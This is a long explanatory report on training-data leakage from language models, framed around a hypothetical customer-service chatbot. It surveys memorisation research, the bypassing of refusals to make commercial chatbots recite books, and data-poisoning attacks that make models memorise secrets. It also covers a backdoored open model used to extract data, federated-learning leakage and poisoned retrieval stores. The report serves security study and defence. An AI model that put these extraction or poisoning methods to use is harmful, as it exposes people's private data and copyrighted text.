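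Text that is repeated in the training data is easier to recover. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested open models whose complete training data is public, so they could look up every output. When an output contained a long stretch of training text, the first 50 tokens of that stretch usually occurred many times in the data, with a median of 4 to 149 occurrences across their tests. The models also reproduced some passages that occurred only once. More training on the same data strengthens memorisation too. As one of the models was trained further on a collection of Danish text, its score for near-verbatim reproduction of that collection rose from 0.038 to 0.046. Larger models can also retain more detail, according to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026).

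A model is less likely to memorise a rare detail, but if it does, the unusual words around that detail can prompt the model to reproduce it. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied API keys, the long random strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. They argue that even a random key is at risk if it appears in several code repositories or beside distinctive cues such as the service's name.

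### What the attacker already knows

"The model leaks its training data" can mean several things, depending on how much the attacker knew beforehand.

Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker already holds the record, so the result reveals little unless the set itself is sensitive, such as the chats of a debt-advice service. The usual method checks whether the model assigns the record an unusually high probability. This method normally needs calibration, and Barmina and colleagues note that researchers dispute its reliability on language models. An attacker with output-only access doesn't see the probabilities.

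A stronger claim is that the model will complete a record from its opening. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, prompt the model with the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 word for word. A match is good evidence of memorisation, but a real attacker would need the opening. The most worrying claim is that someone can obtain a record without knowing any of it. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Nasr and colleagues called text that can be obtained this way "extractable" and text that needs its exact opening "discoverable".

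The former partner falls somewhere in between. He knows the customer's name, her old address and perhaps that she had trouble with the wiring, but not how the chat began.

### Asking the same thing many times

Chatbots choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. If a record comes up with probability *p* on each try, the chance that *N* tries all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

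$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each try has a probability *p* = 0.01 of recovering a record, an attacker who makes *N* = 300 tries has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of recovering it at least once. As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance. A developer who tries each prompt once would have a 99% chance of missing this record.

The formula assumes a fixed *p*, but *p* varies widely from record to record. Barmina and colleagues gave their models the openings of 1,000 training documents from each collection and sampled ten continuations of each. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens from the training data. If every opening had been equally likely to produce such a stretch, ten tries would have produced at least one for 61% to 77% of the openings, but they did so for only 21.1% to 35.9%. Some openings produce training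 text repeatedly, while for most, ten tries are far too few.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text repeated prompting could recover. It calculates the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, would continue each passage of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. By the paper's measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but 100,000 tries per passage would give a 95% chance of an exact match for only 12.3% of it. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can count as memorised if that is far higher than chance would predict. An attacker sending a thousand prompts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing that passage.

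### From GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

Carlini and colleagues carried out the best-known early attack in 2021, on OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated many passages with the model and ranked them by the probability it assigned to each. Much of what they found was duplicated material such as software licences and code, but they also found personal identifiers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that this approach reduces extraction to membership inference, since the attacker generates candidates and then works out which ones came from the training set.

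In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT recite training text. Chatbots had looked safer because their later training teaches them to hold a conversation, so they tend to reply to half a paragraph instead of finishing it. To rule out coincidence, the researchers counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a large collection of the kind that developers train on. The longest string they recovered was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). AI companies have been refining their protections against such leaks, which include training models to refuse and filtering their output.

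Ahmed and colleagues tested these protections on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found a way around their safeguards. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Safeguards to get around first | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation prompts |
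|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The shares include only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The researchers also tried the attack on a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and it failed on every model, as expected.

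GPT-4.1's 4% is a poor measure of what the model retains, because it reflects a refusal at the end of chapter one. The model's refusals varied between attempts, and starting from later chapters could bring out other memorised text. Training a model to refuse hides memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4o. Given a plot summary, the standard model wrote its own version of the story, but a fine-tuned copy reproduced long excerpts from the real book.

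These are the study's best results, but most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised heavily, and they used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking of the companies. All four models date from 2025. When the researchers warned the companies in September 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. A famous novel is also a poor stand-in for a customer's chat, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet.

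Zhao and colleagues looked for data closer to private secrets in more recent models, and recovered a few API keys from Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 using output-only access. All the keys were also public on GitHub, where programmers often upload them by mistake, so an attacker could have found them with a search engine. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not check whether any still worked. The experiment nevertheless shows that a modern commercial model can memorise a short random string and reproduce it in an ordinary chat window.

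### Recovering fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data resembles Fenwick's chats more than novels do. It usually consists of conversations, there is much less of it than pre-training text, and it comes late in training.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered such data without knowing any of it in advance. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, whose first round of fine-tuning used 939,000 example conversations. These conversations, unlike pre-training text, contain special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote both a user's question and an answer. They collected a million of these outputs and looked for the nearest match to each in the training set.

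Almost none of the recovered examples matched the training data when the researchers compared spelling. Comparing embeddings, which capture meaning, gave at least ten times as many matches. In one case the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. A fresh model trained on the recovered data came close to the original on most benchmarks, so this kind of extraction would be a serious loss for a company that wants to keep its training recipe secret. Customers have less to fear from approximate copies, since an address with the wrong house number is useless, but the gist of someone's story could still be embarrassing.

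Users' messages may be recoverable even though fine-tuning usually trains a model only to produce the response, treating the message as given. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained in maths by reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although the training rewarded only correct answers. The probability of the model generating certain questions rose during training from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. By the 3/*p* rule, that cuts the number of tries an attacker needs from 300 billion to 300,000. The researchers could not explain the effect. Their attack doesn't transfer directly to commercial chatbots, because the providers insert the markers it relies on, although an attacker might find a way to imitate them.

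Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had much less success extracting word-for-word copies in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a public set of instructions and answers, then sent it 10,000 instructions. None of its answers exactly matched those in the training data. But when they corrected the model after every token, so that it always continued from the true answer, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time.

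Those two results fit together. If each token had an independent 83% chance of being right, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be

$$0.83^{50} \approx 0.00009$$

or about one in 11,000. One early slip, such as starting with "Here's" instead of the first word of the code, sends the rest of the answer in another direction. Li, Wu and colleagues built an attack that looks for the points where the model was unsure and tries the alternatives. The recovered text was on average about 10% closer to the original than with plain prompting. It requires token probabilities, though nearly all of the 14 providers they surveyed either offered these or planned to. It also requires the attacker to know at least part of each record. When they tried two methods that need no such knowledge, with 10,000 outputs each, their software reported some matches, but checking by hand showed that none was genuine.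 Most were generic strings such as lists of multiple-choice options.

Barbero and colleagues' untargeted extraction worked better partly because they generated a million samples, compared them with a training set of nearly a million examples, and counted matches in meaning. Someone looking for any interesting record in a large training set is far more likely to succeed than someone looking for one woman's address.

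### Does later training bury personal details?

Fenwick retrains every week, so newer chats might push older ones out of the weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested something similar with pairs of names and email addresses from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They taught the pairs to six small open models, then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. Prompting recovered fewer of the addresses after the Wikipedia training than before it.

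To simulate an attacker, they had each model guess addresses, kept the guesses to which the model gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on them without using correct answers. This raised the share of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the share rose from 42% to 63% in a model trained on the real pairs but did not rise in a matched model that wasn't. Traces of the pairs had therefore survived the Wikipedia training, much as the backdoors in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments survived clean tuning.

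This attack requires the model's weights, so it mainly threatens models that companies release openly. Enron email addresses can also usually be worked out from people's names. Recovery fell sharply with random pairings, which are more like a person and her street address.

Barmina and colleagues give a rougher idea of how slowly memorised text fades. After one of their models had trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly in Danish, the share of its outputs containing a long stretch of the original English data fell from 13.6% to 11.4%. A third of the new training data came from the original collection, which would have refreshed some of the memorised text, but a company that reuses old chats alongside new ones would have the same effect.

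### Real records and invented ones

Researchers can check extracted text against the training set or a good copy of it. An attacker usually has neither, and language models are good at making up plausible details. Zhao and colleagues measured the problem by creating 500 new API keys, 100 for each of five services, and fine-tuning three small models on code that contained them. Their attack recovered an average of 35 to 49 of each 100 keys, depending on the model. But only 2% to 24% of the plausible candidates were genuine, depending on the service.

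An outsider can test an API key by trying to use it, but will find it much harder to check whether a stranger really told a chatbot about a debt or an illness.

A model can sometimes complete a text correctly without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues gave the largest OLMo 2 model 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles, some from its training data and some from articles dated after its training ended. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the articles it had seen and 1.84% of those it could not have seen, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. For 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which is why researchers insist on long matches. Personal details are short, but length matters less if they are random. A model is very unlikely to guess a ten-digit phone number, but it can easily predict an email address made of a first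 name, a surname and a company.

This uncertainty makes extraction hardly worth the trouble for most attackers. The former partner has an easier task, because he wants a single fact and can check the answer himself. If the assistant gave him five candidate addresses and one was right, he could find it by driving to each.

### Are customers' chats more exposed than web pages?

There are good reasons to think so. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand chats may train on them several times, and little further training follows to weaken the model's memory of them before release. Personal details may also be repeated within the chats. A customer who contacts Fenwick three times about the same fault may give her address each time, and the assistant will probably repeat it back to her, so the address also appears in the text the model is trained to produce.

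The evidence supports this. Even without their more elaborate attack, Zhao and colleagues recovered 28% to 44% of the keys from models they had fine-tuned on a small set. When Barmina and colleagues gave their models the openings of pre-training documents, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the continuations matched the document's next 50 tokens. The two experiments measured different things, and the keys came from a far smaller and more uniform set than a week of customer service chats, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about Fenwick. These studies don't show what the rate would be for a single address in thousands of chats.

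Accidental leaks seem much less likely than deliberate ones. When Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with ordinary sentences, between 0.4% and 2.8% of the outputs contained a long stretch of training text, and much of that text was boilerplate such as licence notices. The models had no chat training, and chat-trained models might behave differently. A customer who asks about her router is unlikely to receive someone else's address unless the assistant copies it from a stored note.

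All of this assumes that the attacker can only prompt the model. At Fenwick, the attacker can also write to the training data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples can make a model memorise a secret the attacker has never seen.

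## Can poisoned contributions make a model leak other people's data?

In laboratory tests, poisoned contributions can make a model leak other people's data, and a few dozen planted records are sometimes enough. The idea comes from older computer security, where someone who can tamper with a system often finds a way to read it too. For example, a flaw in some past web browsers let an attacker read a victim's other emails by sending them a specially written one. With such cases in mind, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) asked in *Truth Serum* whether an attacker who can write to a model's training data can use that access to read other people's entries. If so, poisoning, an attack on integrity, opens the way to extraction, an attack on confidentiality.

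### From writing to reading

The simplest example in *Truth Serum* is a classifier that labels a new record by a majority vote among the most similar records it has stored, say the closest three. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record, labelled "high risk", is in a hospital's data. The attacker adds two exact copies of it, one labelled "high risk" and one "low risk", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "low risk", and then asks the classifier to label the patient's record. If the real record is there, the three closest matches are that record and the two exact copies, so "high risk" wins two to one. If it isn't, the three closest matches are the attacker's three records, so "low risk" wins two to one.

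The attacker would have learned nothing from adding many correct copies, because the classifier would then output "high risk" whether or not the real record was in the training data. The poison has to make the output depend on whether the victim's record is present.

The same principle worked, though less effectively, on language models. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in which they had hidden a random six-digit number after a passage known to the attacker. The attacker planted that passage 64 more times with meaningless filler in place of the number. This taught the model to assign high probability to the filler and low probability to any number, so the small boost that training gave the true number stood out. The attacker then ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. Poisoning reduced the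 guesses needed to find half of the secret numbers from 9,018 to 230.

The filler alone reduced the number of guesses needed only about 3.5-fold. To get the full 39-fold reduction, the attacker also had to choose the passage in front of the secret, as the designer of a form might. The attacker had to see the model's probabilities, which most chatbot customers can't, and to know at least the last eight tokens (about six words) before the secret.

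### Teaching a model to memorise numbers

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works even if the attacker can see only the model's outputs. The attacker plants short, harmless-looking texts that each end in a made-up personal number, such as a card number. Training on these texts makes the model more likely to memorise numbers that appear in similar contexts. When a real person's number turns up later in the training data, the model tends to memorise it too, and the attacker then prompts for it.

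In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Enron's emails. The secret was a 12-digit number that appeared twice. Without poisoning, no model produced it. With 50 planted texts that had nothing in common with the victim's, about 10% of the models produced all 12 digits. The attack worked much better when the attacker knew roughly what kind of text would surround the number. When the secret followed a short biography of the victim, planting a biography of Alexander Hamilton raised the success rate to 40%.

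Timing limits this attack. The planted texts must come before the secret in training, and the attacker must extract the secret soon afterwards, because prompting recovered nothing after 1,000 further training steps on clean data. Most of the reported success rates apply only if the attacker can query the model as soon as it has trained on the secret, which a customer could not do.

The habit of memorising secrets that poisoning teaches a model lasts longer than the secrets themselves. In one test, Panda and colleagues planted the poisoned texts a third of the way through pre-training, then trained on clean text for 10,000 steps before the secret appeared. The attack still succeeded about 30% of the time. An attacker could therefore plant material at Fenwick one week and wait for other customers' details to arrive the next. Whether a detail could still be extracted on Monday morning would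 depend on how much training followed it on Sunday night.

### Asking a model for other people's questions

Both of those attacks target a number in a context that the attacker knows or can guess. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who wants whatever other people contributed and knows only its general subject. Companies often build fine-tuning sets from outsiders' material, either by accepting submitted questions and answers or by keeping users' chats with a hosted model. The attacker contributes a small part of this material and can later query the finished model but see only its outputs.

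A chatbot mostly answers questions and rarely writes them, so ordinary prompting seldom brings out what users typed. An attacker can change this by contributing, alongside ordinary questions and answers, records in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the reply is one of the attacker's own questions. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including questions on other topics and from other contributors. This attack needs only a plain request, whereas Barbero and colleagues' method relies on hidden markers.

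Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,040 ordinary records at a time. The records came from two public datasets, OpenMathInstruct-2 (maths problems) and AceReason (maths and programming problems). The attacker then asked each model for questions on a long list of topics, 100 times per topic on average. A training question counted as extracted nearly verbatim if at least one answer differed from it in no more than about a fifth of the characters (a quarter for AceReason). They did not count questions that the attacker had contributed.

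The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-14B with the maths problems. Near-verbatim extraction rose from 2.38% without poisoning to 8.84% with 50 poisoned records, or from about 120 questions to about 445. The other combinations varied a good deal:

| Model and data | No poison | 50 submitted records | 100 submitted records | 100 records made by chatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.84% | 4.55% | 6.48% | 2.96% |
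| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 2.31% | 2.79% | 2.77% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, maths | 1.85% | 3.15% | 4.47% | 2.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths | 2.38% | 8.84% | 8.44% | 3.49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and code | 1.19% | 0.84% | 1.28% | 1.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths and code | 1.90% | 5.85% | 6.07% | 2.14% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, maths and code | 1.21% | 5.97% | 5.53% | 1.87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths and code | 1.84% | 2.28% | 2.59% | 2.76% |

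The same model could be very vulnerable on one dataset and barely affected on the other. Poisoning hardly changed how much Llama leaked on the maths problems but tripled it on the mixed set, while the reverse was true of Qwen2.5-14B. The results don't explain why, so it would be hard to predict how much a new model would leak.

The last column is closest to a customer's position. The attacker writes only the user's side of each chat, and a hosted model writes the questions and answers that go into the training data. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, the rate reached 3.49%, a gain less than a fifth of that from submitting 100 complete records. Furukawa and Oprea suggest that the hosted model's questions were repetitive or unlike the real ones. In the complete-record version, they took the attacker's questions from the same dataset as everyone else's, which makes the attack look stronger than it would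 be for an outsider who has to write or find similar material.

Attackers can extract more data by making more attempts. With 1,000 attempts per topic instead of 100, extraction from Qwen2.5-7B on maths rose from 6.48% to 19.31%, or nearly a thousand of the 5,040 questions. A larger training set did not help defend against the attack. With 100 poisoned records, the rate for the same model stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% as the ordinary data grew from 2,500 records to 10,000. Without poisoning, the rate was only 0.90% at the largest size. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

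The attack even outperformed one by a much more powerful attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which a company publishes an open model with a backdoor already in it, waits for others to fine-tune the model on private data, and uses the backdoor to extract their users' questions. In Furukawa and Oprea's comparison, 100 records from an ordinary contributor gave higher near-verbatim rates than the backdoor for every model on both datasets.

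### What those rates mean for private details

Much of the extra leakage depended on how the models were trained. Furukawa and Oprea trained them to predict the users' questions as well as the answers. When they trained them to predict only the answers, as companies usually do, the rate for the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B on maths fell from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% without poisoning. In a test on the mixed dataset, poisoning that model slightly lowered the rate. However, poisoning still increased looser matches, which had to keep only the meaning of a question, in all four combinations they tried. Training only on the assistant's replies would therefore help Fenwick, except with details that the assistant repeats back to customers.

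A near-verbatim copy can also get the important part wrong, such as the place name in an address. In one of the paper's examples, Llama reproduced a long programming problem almost in full but changed "havana" to "haiti" in one place and altered a few other details.

The attacker would have trouble telling which questions were real, because the attack yields more than 20,000 answers with a few hundred genuine questions among them. Furukawa and Oprea have a partial remedy. They noticed that answers on a topic tend to be closer to real training questions when a separate model predicts those answers poorly, so they directed more of their queries to such topics. This improved extraction in nearly every comparison, but usually by less than half a percentage point.

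Poisoning also made little difference to an attacker who wanted to copy the company's model. The researchers collected the target model's answers to extracted questions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the questions and answers. On a measure of how closely its answers matched the reference answers, the copy scored 31.0 with poisoning and 30.3 without, compared with 32.5 for the target and 24.0 for a model with no such training. The researchers chose the best questions by comparing them with the originals, so a real attacker would probably do worse in either case.

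On a set of finance and everyday instructions averaging 12 tokens, poisoning raised the near-verbatim rate for Llama and Mistral but lowered it for both Qwen models. Customers' opening messages to Fenwick are probably more like these instructions than like a page of programming instructions.

### Decoys around a secret

The attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* targets one person's secret, such as a US Social Security number, in a type of record that the attacker knows. The loss in its name is the quantity that training reduces. For a piece of text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that text, so more probable text has a lower loss.

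A model trained on many similar records learns that a nine-digit number belongs at a certain point in them. It treats most nine-digit numbers as about equally likely, so its loss is about the same for each. The loss may be slightly lower for the real number than for similar ones, but not by enough for the model to produce it.

The attacker plants decoys, which are copies of the record with other numbers in it, and uses them to raise the loss around the real one. In the most direct version, training minimises

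$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\text{real records}} \mathcal{L} \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{decoys}} \mathcal{L}$$

where α sets how much the decoys count. Because of the minus sign, training makes the decoys less likely while it makes the real records more likely. The model can no longer do well by treating all nine-digit numbers as plausible, since that would make the decoys plausible too. The easiest way left to reduce the loss on the real record is to memorise its number. The attacker doesn't need to know that number, because the victim's own record pulls the loss down in the right place.

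A hundred decoys cannot cover a billion possible numbers, so the method relies on the model responding to other wrong numbers much as it does to the decoys. The attack depends on how far the secret's loss is below that of the surrounding numbers. On GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, about 100 decoys per secret worked best. Using 50 had little effect, and using 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack by raising the surrounding loss too far.

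The researchers considered three kinds of attacker. The most powerful can change the training objective, as a corrupt employee might, and apply the formula directly. The researchers planted 100 invented secrets in the training data of nine models, ranging from 82 million to 13 billion parameters. After the attack, each model assigned a probability above one half to at least 99 of the 100 secrets.

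The second kind of attacker can only contribute data. This attacker wants the decoys to become less likely, but ordinary training makes every example more likely. The researchers therefore added a short string of tokens to each decoy, calculated so that ordinary training on it would push the weights in roughly the direction that the minus sign would have. The attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's to calculate the string.

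For this data-only version, *Loss Landscape Poisoning* reports that 86% of the secrets leaked. That figure matches the average share of secrets, across the nine models, that got a probability above 0.3. A secret with that probability has at least a 94% chance of appearing in eight tries. With a threshold of 0.5, the share ranged from 54% on the smallest model to 100% on two of the three Llama models. Before poisoning, no model gave more than 15% of the secrets a probability above 0.1.

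Conditions in the experiment favoured the attacker. The models were trained on each secret 20 times, whereas Furukawa and Oprea used three passes through the data. Targeting 100 people took about 10,000 poisoned records, which would be hard to hide in a small company's weekly data, though an attacker targeting one person would need only about 100. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can change a model, stopped the models from generating the secrets, but the researchers still recovered some by measuring the loss.

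### When several parties train one model

The third kind of attacker takes part in federated learning, a way for several organisations or devices to train one model without handing over their data. A server sends every participant the current weights. Each participant trains on its own records and sends back the changed weights, which the server averages into a new version before starting another round. Hospitals could train a shared model this way while each kept its patients' notes on its own computers.

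The shared model can leak private data even when nobody poisons it, although many people expect this arrangement to protect privacy because the records never leave their owners and the averaging seems to preserve only general patterns. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, where they trained models on Enron emails divided among four participants for 60 rounds, using each email only once. In the later rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model given the first 80% of an email completed the rest almost word for word about 1.5% of the time.

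Participants also see much more than a chatbot's customers do, because they receive the weights after every round. Suppose *c* participants each send in a change, *G* is the average of all the changes, and *G*ₐ is the attacker's own. The average of everyone else's changes is then

$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_a}{c-1}$$

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this subtraction to recover other participants' sentences. The method proposes sentences that might have been in the data and works out how training on each would have changed the weights. If it finds the matching change in *R*, it accepts the sentence, subtracts its effect and searches what remains for more. Without any poisoning, it recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, with no false matches. But each participant in the experiment sent the result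 of a single training step. Guo and colleagues' participants took 200 steps per round, which would probably make individual sentences much harder to separate.

Poisoning can go further and force the shared model to memorise a chosen person's secret. In federated learning the attacker runs part of the training, so it doesn't need to disguise the decoys. It can negate the loss on them in its own training objective and send in the result. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* tested this with ten participants, one of them malicious. The malicious participant trained only on decoys, aimed at 100 secrets that the others held. After 80 rounds, the shared models gave between 83% and 100% of those secrets a probability above one half, compared with at most 7% without the attack. The attacker could then extract secrets by prompting the shared model.

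The attacker's changes made up a tenth of the average in that experiment. In a network of thousands of phones they would count for much less, so the result applies better to a small group of hospitals or banks. The server also accepted every participant's changes without checking them. The researchers tested four checks on GPT-2 Small. Two failed to remove the attacker, and a third removed the attacker along with several honest participants. The fourth, AlignIns, removed only the attacker. It compares the direction of each participant's changes with the overall direction.

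Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets organisations train on their combined data without seeing each other's share, does not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it hides the inputs but does not stop a participant from choosing poisoned ones, so it can work as designed and still produce a model that leaks more. In their test with two parties, one deliberately mislabelled its half of an image collection, which made it easier to tell which images the other had used. To identify half of those images correctly, the attacker had to accept a false-alarm rate of 24% without poisoning, but only 3% with it.

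### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | What the attacker must know in advance | Poisoned records | Access needed later | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | The words just before the secret, and its format | 64 | Probabilities | A ranked list of guesses at a number |
| Panda and colleagues | The rough kind of text around the secret, for the best results | 50 to 100 | Output-only, soon after training | A number |
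| Furukawa and Oprea | The subject of the training data | 50 to 100 in all | Output-only, with tens of thousands of queries | Other people's questions, mixed with invented ones |
| *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, data only | The text around the secret, its format and the type of model | About 100 per secret | Output-only | A chosen person's secret |

Furukawa and Oprea's attack is the most realistic, since anyone can find out what a company's chatbot is for, and the filters they tried missed most of the poisoned records. But it returns whatever questions on a topic the model happens to have retained. The attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* could do much more harm to a particular person, but it requires the attacker to know the wording of the victim's record apart from the secret, and to know which model the company uses, which most companies don't announce.

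None of these teams attacked a live product or used real customers' chats, and their language models had at most 14 billion parameters. They tried to extract either secret numbers that they had invented and planted, or maths and programming questions with nothing private in them. Poisoning made models leak more in most of these experiments, so it is reasonable to expect the same in a product, but the rates could be very different.

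At Fenwick, the former partner doesn't match any of these attackers well. He can write only his own side of a chat, which was the weakest position in Furukawa and Oprea's tests. Asking for stories about moving house would also bring up other people's stories as readily as hers. Someone who wanted customers' stories in bulk, no matter whose, would be more likely to succeed. The former partner's best opportunity would be text that Fenwick writes itself. If the assistant confirms every engineer's visit with the same sentence, including the customer's name and address, anyone who has booked a visit knows the exact wording around every other customer's address.

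## Is it safer to store user material for retrieval than to train on it?

An attacker cannot prompt a customer's address out of a model's weights if the company never trained the model on it. The company can instead put user material in a retrieval store. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* advises developers to keep user-supplied information in a vector database, a retrieval store searched by embeddings, because they can then adjust the material without retraining the model.

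The advice is right about repair, but it doesn't settle who can read the stored material, and OWASP itself includes embeddings among the data that attackers can poison. A store is usually safer than training if the company controls who can add passages and who can read them. Without those controls, a store can leak far more than the model's weights would.

### From a question to a passage

The technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into ingestion, when the software splits a document into chunks and stores their embeddings, and serving, when it looks for the chunks closest to a question. Chunks often overlap a little, and a search commonly returns three to five of them. In many systems a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk, then reorders the results and drops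 the weakest before the rest reach the language model.

The usual measure of similarity between a question *q* and a chunk *c* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, *e*:

$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_c}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_c\rVert}$$

Some retrieval systems score a chunk by the dot product of its embedding and the query's, without dividing by the embeddings' lengths. An attacker can then raise a chunk's score by making its embedding longer, as well as by bringing its direction closer to the query's. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found these systems especially easy to poison.

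### What a store makes easier

Each chunk is a separate entry, so a company can attach a source, a date and an owner to it. If Fenwick finds a fraudster's phone number in a forum post, staff can delete the post. If they logged which chunks went into each answer, they can also find out which customers saw the number and call them. If Fenwick had trained the model on the post instead, staff could not delete it from the weights or trace which answers drew on it.

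Deletion still depends on somebody noticing the problem, and it doesn't reach copies that the assistant has already written into its own notes.

### What a planted passage has to do

Adding a false passage to a store is not enough to change an answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions. The search must return the passage for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The chance of success is therefore

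$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{swayed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

To succeed, a planted text must be retrieved and must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition. They added five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, without access to the search model or the language model, and got the answer they wanted 97% of the time. Both conditions must therefore have been met at least 97% of the time.

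Later researchers found the attack much weaker in stores that resemble real ones. Zhang and colleagues found this after adding more passages containing the correct answer, which a large collection would often have. Splitting documents also weakens the attack, because a cut can separate the part of the planted text that matches the question from the part with the false answer. Users also phrase questions in their own way, and Hu and colleagues found that slight rewording could halve an attack's effect.

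These obstacles mostly stop attackers who ignore them:

| Change to the test | Basic attack before | Basic attack after | Stronger attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More correct passages in the store (Zhang and colleagues) | 62% | 11% | 50% |
| Splitting and reranking, with GPT-4o (Nie and colleagues) | 88% | 13% | 92% |
| Keyword search added to embedding search (Thornton) | 38% | 0% | 20–44% |

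For the second test, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*) wrote passages in which every chunk made sense on its own and contained the false answer. The result is impressive, but their main attack assumed access to open models similar to the target's reranker, and GPT-4o answered only 45% of the questions correctly even without an attack. Hu and colleagues needed less access. They used stand-in systems to train a model to write poisoned text, and under realistic conditions it planted false facts up to 1.68 times as effectively as earlier methods.

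The figures in the third test, from Thornton's *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), measure how often a search returned both documents of a planted pair, regardless of the model's answer. In a separate test, Thornton put such pairs into the input of five models, and the attack's success rate ranged from 47% (GPT-5.3) to 93% (Llama 4). His defence combines the embedding score with a keyword score, so text tuned to match on embeddings alone ranks lower. Thornton tested the stronger attack, which targeted both scores, on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941. Fewer documents competed for the top places, so the 20% to 44% may be too high for a large store.

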